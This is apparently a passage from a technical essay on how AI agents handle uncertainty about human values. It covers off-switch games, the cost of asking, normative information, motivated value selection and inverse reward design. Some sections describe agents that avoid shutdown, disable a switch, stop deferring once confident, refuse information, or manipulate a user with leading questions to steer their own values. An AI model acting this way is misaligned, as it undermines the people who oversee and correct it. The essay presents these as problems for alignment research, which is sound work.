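An agent that can ask therefore needs more than the posterior mean of the utility function, which is enough only for an agent that will learn nothing further. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) showed this in 1,000 simulations. In each, a robot saw 30 noisy preferences and had to act, do nothing or defer to the person. Robots that kept only the single most probable utility function never deferred. Robots that used any of three approximations to the full posterior sometimes deferred, and the differences between these approximations were small.

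### The cost of asking

Questions take time and attention. If asking one lowers utility by c, an agent whose action has an expected utility of zero should ask only when 0.4σ is greater than c, which means σ is above about 2.5c. This comparison requires σ and c to be in the same unit.

The utility U equals S × Z, where S is the unknown scale and Z has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. If S and Z are independent, the value of asking is proportional to the mean of S. The table assumes that asking reduces utility by 1. Its third column gives the value of asking when Z has a mean of zero, which is when asking is most valuable.

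| Prior for the scale | Mean scale | Value of asking | When the agent asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 1 | 0.40 | Never |
| Lognormal, median 1, spread 0.5 | 1.13 | 0.45 | Never |
| Lognormal, median 1, spread ln 10 | 14.2 | 5.7 | Unless it is at least 86% sure whether the action is good |
| Half-Cauchy | Infinite | Infinite | Always |

An agent with either of the first two priors never asks about any action, however unsure it is whether the action is good. If the true scale is 10, each question would have been worth up to 4, but the narrow prior gives that scale almost no probability. With the half-Cauchy prior, the agent asks even when it is 99.9 per cent sure that the action is good, and it would do so at any finite loss of utility. Cutting off the prior makes the mean finite, but whether the agent asks can then depend on the cut-off. A question is worth 1.2 under a half-Cauchy prior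 cut off at 100 and 2.3 under one cut off at 10,000, so if asking lowers utility by 2, only an agent with the second prior asks.

The designer can avoid this dependence by making the cost of asking proportional to the unknown scale S. If asking gains 0.4S and costs 0.1S, the gain exceeds the cost at every scale, so the agent should ask regardless of its prior over S. Comparisons give no absolute scale on which to express a cost, so Benavoli and colleagues set the cost of each message to a fraction of |u(o)|, where u(o) is the utility of the status quo. But adding a constant to the utility function changes |u(o)|, so the cost depends on where the prior places zero. A fraction of the utility gap between two reference outcomes would still grow with the scale, but adding a constant would not change it.

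A designer can widen the prior to make the agent ask more often, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty made it more inclined to ask but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### Objections to the off-switch model

The calculation assumes the person makes no mistakes. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, to use an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. If the robot is certain that U is 1 and the person chooses with a precision of 1, she allows the action only 73 per cent of the time, so asking her is worse than acting by 0.27 on average. If the robot instead thinks U has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, asking the same person gains about 0.6, compared with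 0.76 for a person who makes no mistakes.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to other beliefs and other kinds of human behaviour, and finds that the decision depends on whether the robot trusts itself or the person more. A small example shows how scale enters. Suppose one utility function, with probability p, makes the action worth 1, and another makes it worth −s. The person judges correctly with probability q. Asking is better than acting if

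s > p(1 − q) / ((1 − p)q).

When s is 1, the robot should ask only if the person is right more often than it is. But if the robot is 95 per cent sure and the person is right 80 per cent of the time, the robot should still ask when s is above 4.75. Whether the robot should defer to someone less reliable than itself therefore depends on s, the exchange rate between the two functions.

The model also assumes that the person knows everything relevant about the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let the robot have private information in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They found that the best joint strategy sometimes has the robot avoid shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational. Letting the two communicate never lowers their expected payoff, but limited communication can make the robot defer less often.

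Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model is also limited because the person's veto is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. Some alignment researchers object more generally that an agent has less reason to defer the more it has learned. With a mean of zero and a penalty of 1 for asking, the agent stops asking when σ falls to about 2.5. This does little harm if it has learned the right utility function, because vetoes would then rarely help. It is dangerous if the posterior has narrowed around a wrong one, perhaps because the right one was never among the candidates, since the agent then stops asking when a veto would be most useful.

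*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why an agent might not defer. The agent might not be certain that it will learn people's actual preferences, as in the toddler's case, or it might not value learning at all. The second is possible because some theories of rational choice imply that an agent should avoid free information.

### When two kinds of information conflict

In *The Value of Normative Information*, Russell (2021) asks whether it is always worth learning the answer to a normative question, meaning a question about what one ought to value or how one ought to choose. In his first example, Rita can keep a sticker worth 32 or stake it on a coin toss that pays 96 for heads and 0 for tails. She gives equal probability to two theories of choice. Under expected utility theory, the gamble is worth 48. Under a risk-averse theory, each improvement over the worst result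 is multiplied by the square of its probability, so the gamble is worth ¼ × 96 = 24.

Rita can ask an oracle which theory is right and then do what that theory recommends. She will get 96 or 0 if expected utility theory is right and 32 if the risk-averse theory is. This plan is worth 40 under expected utility theory and 22 under the risk-averse theory. Gambling without asking is worth more under both (48 and 24), because each theory's valuation of the plan includes the cases in which Rita follows the other theory. To make asking worthwhile, Russell evaluates the plan under each theory only in the cases where that theory is correct. The plan then averages ½ × 48 + ½ × 32 = 40, compared with 36 for gambling and 32 for keeping the sticker.

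This change creates a conflict with ordinary factual information. Russell's second example is Rico, who is also unsure which of the two theories is right. He can take a guaranteed 23 or a gamble. The gamble pays 23 if expected utility theory is right, and its payoff depends on two coins if the risk-averse theory is right.

| First coin | Second coin | Payoff if the risk-averse theory is right |
|---|---|---|
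| Heads | Heads | 96 |
| Heads | Tails | 0 |
| Tails | Either | 32 |

Under the risk-averse theory, the gamble is worth (¾)² × 32 + (¼)² × 64 = 22 before either toss, so Rico should take the 23. But if he learns before choosing that the first coin landed heads, the gamble is worth ¼ × 96 = 24, and if it landed tails, the gamble is worth 32. He will gamble either way. Looking at the coin therefore leads him to a choice that he now thinks is worse, so he should refuse to look.

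The argument assumes that aversion to risk in utility might be rational, and that every theory with nonzero probability can at least break a tie. It doesn't apply to an agent that is unsure only about which outcomes are valuable and averages the candidate utility functions at a fixed exchange rate. Such an agent can value both kinds of information. Russell also proves that an agent that always values normative information, including partial answers, must rank options by adding up one utility function for each theory. This supports fixed weights, although it doesn't determine which weights to use. He is unsure which principle to give up when risk-averse theories remain possible.

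### Steering towards larger numbers

An agent that can influence which utility function it learns may have a reason to favor a particular one. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that is evenly split between valuing cakes and valuing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask which is right, and it has worked out that the answer will be cake. If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will stay evenly split and cause three deaths, which scores ½ × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would ask, because asking would score 3 and not asking would score 1.5.

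The booking assistant could do the same by choosing its words, and the scale of the utility functions would determine which answer it manipulates the traveller into giving. Suppose one leading question always gets the answer "time", another always gets "money", and a neutral question gets the truth. The assistant believes whatever the traveller answers. The best option is worth 10 under the time function and 5 under the money function, so the assistant expects 10 from the first leading question, 5 from the second and 7.5 from the neutral one, and it asks the first. If the designer multiplies the money function by 3, the best option under that function is worth 15, and the assistant asks the second leading question instead.

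Armstrong's remedy is a condition that he calls conservation of expected ethics. For every utility function u and every action a, the agent's average future probability that u is correct must equal its present probability:

E[P(u is correct | a)] = P(u is correct).

The neutral question satisfies this condition, since the probability assigned to time will move from one half to 0 or 1 with equal chances. The leading questions violate it, because the assistant knows in advance which way the probability will move. An assistant that satisfied the condition would learn nothing from the answer to a leading question and would then book the train, which is worth 6 at its present probabilities. It would therefore do better to ask the neutral question. Similarly, an agent that knows it will hear that cakes are right should already believe that they are.

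The condition applies to probabilities, not to loudness. In the example of the traveller's walk, the probability of time starts at 0.5. It falls to 0.25 if she walks and rises to 0.67 if she doesn't. She walks with probability 0.4, so the average is still 0.5. The loudness of time starts at 0.67 and becomes 0.40 if she walks or 0.80 if she doesn't, which averages 0.64. A reviewer who tested loudness would therefore report a problem where there isn't one.

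Armstrong found that the condition isn't quite enough. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and one of the other, and will find out which is which before it acts. It expects to score 1.5. If someone tells it that the right value is whichever is harder to produce, it expects to score only 1, so it would rather not hear this. Yet the probability of each value remains one half. The condition therefore has to hold given any fact h:

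E[P(u is correct | h, a)] = P(u is correct | h).

An agent that updates a fixed prior by Bayes' rule meets the stronger condition as long as its actions can't affect the fact h or which function is correct. The danger comes when a designer defines the correct function as whatever the person ends up saying, instead of treating her answer as evidence. Armstrong wasn't sure how to build an agent that meets the condition in general, or whether the condition was too strict to be useful.

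He therefore proposed a second method, which compensates the agent for each change of values. When it changes from u to v, it receives the utility it expected under u and gives up the utility it expects under v. It then gains nothing by steering towards a function with larger numbers, because multiplying v by 100 also multiplies the amount it gives up by 100. The method needs finite expected utilities, so it would fail with a scale prior that has an infinite mean. The agent would also sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain under its present values, and it might not protect the mechanism that updates those values.

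### Inverse reward design

As well as learning from choices and answers, the agent can treat a reward function written by a designer as evidence. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function doesn't penalise it, and the robot later drives into some.

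Their method assumes that Alice chose a reward function that works well where she tested it. Let w be the true reward weights, one for each feature of the terrain, and let f be the average amount of each feature that the robot encounters when it follows her reward function on the training map. The probability that she writes down this function is proportional to

e^(β × w · f),

where β measures how good she is at designing rewards. The robot divides by the total of this expression over all the functions she might have written, then multiplies by a prior over w. No behaviour on the training map meets any lava, so the lava entry in f is zero for every function she could have written. The true weight on lava therefore has no effect on the likelihood, and the robot's beliefs about it stay the same as in its prior. As with human choices, the formula contains only the product of β and the weights,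 so Alice's function doesn't reveal the scale.

Calculating the exact total over all possible functions takes too much computation, because the robot must solve a planning problem for each one. The paper presents two approximations. One uses a random sample of functions. The other treats Alice's function as if it were β demonstrations of good behaviour and applies inverse reinforcement learning.

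If the robot maximised its average reward, it would ignore its uncertainty about lava. The researchers instead drew samples from the posterior and had the robot choose the path with the best worst-case reward over the samples. They tested this in a grid called Lavaland by counting how often the robot entered a lava cell. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava.

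In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava, but Alice's function gave no useful information about it. In another, two sensors always agreed during training, but lava looked like the target to one of them and like grass to the other. In both versions, the robot that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than one that took Alice's function literally. A harder version replaced the terrain labels with 50 numerical features. Inverse reward design still worked well when Alice's reward was a linear function of those features. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, which misled the literal robot. The other robot had to find a linear reward function that explained behaviour planned on the classifier's labels. Because those labels don't depend linearly on the features,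 it was harder for the robot to infer the reward and estimate its uncertainty about it.

These were small simulations with linear rewards, and the researchers generated the flawed reward functions themselves instead of collecting them from human designers. Their simple model of designers' mistakes leaves out systematic bias.

### Why worst-case planning needs a shared baseline

As with the minimum of an ensemble, adding a constant to one sampled reward function can change which option has the best worst case. The table shows a long path and a shortcut through lava under two sampled reward functions.

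| | First sample | Second sample | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long path | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shortcut | 3 | −5 | −5 |
| Long path, 10 added to the second sample | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Shortcut, 10 added to the second sample | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The robot takes the long path with the original numbers and the shortcut with the new ones. Such constants arise easily. For example, shifting the features' zero point by a fixed amount adds a different constant to each sample, because each sample weights the features differently.

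Hadfield-Menell and colleagues deal with this in their appendix by measuring every sample's reward from a shared reference point. They compare three.

| Reference point | Effect on the robot |
|---|---|
| The starting state | It tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure |
| The average features from training | It tends to behave as it would have in training |
| A combined score for all possible paths | It looks for a path that compares well with the others under every sample |

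The average features from training worked best. The researchers thought this was because the test maps resembled the training maps, and they expected the best choice to depend on the situation. Taking the worst case separately at each step was also much more reliable than taking it once for the whole path. This is because the robot can rely on different samples to mark different kinds of terrain as dangerous, whereas with whole paths a single sample has to be right about all of them.

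A shared baseline fixes the offset but not the scale. Suppose that, measured from the baseline, path X is worth 2 under the first sample and 4 under the second, while path Y is worth 3 and 1. The worst cases are 2 for X and 1 for Y, so the robot chooses X. Multiplying the second sample by ten changes the worst cases to 2 and 3, so the robot chooses Y. The sample with the smallest scale tends to determine the choice when every path is better than the baseline, and the sample with the largest scale tends to determine it when every path is worse.

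Later work dealt with the two problems separately. In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues introduced a regulariser that removes the constants, and in 2024, Vuorio and colleagues used rescaling to set the scale.

Worst-case planning can also make an agent refuse free information, even when the samples share a baseline and scale. Suppose a bet on a fair coin is worth 10 on heads under one sample, 10 on tails under the other, and nothing otherwise. Its expected value is 5 under both samples, so the agent prefers it to a guaranteed 4. If the agent sees how the coin landed before choosing, the bet is worth nothing under one of the samples, so it takes the 4. Its worst-case value is therefore 5 if it doesn't look at the coin and 4 if it does, so it prefers not to look.

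Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a more practical drawback of avoiding everything unfamiliar, which is that the robot will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. They suggest that it should use its uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer questions. Suppose a shortcut through lava adds 2 to the robot's reward by shortening the trip, and the robot's belief about the reward for crossing the lava itself has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. A robot that simply maximises its average reward would take the shortcut. By the off-switch formula, asking first is worth about 3.1, so the robot should ask if a question reduces its reward by 1. If the standard deviation in its prior is 1 instead, asking is worth less than 0.01, and the robot crosses without asking.
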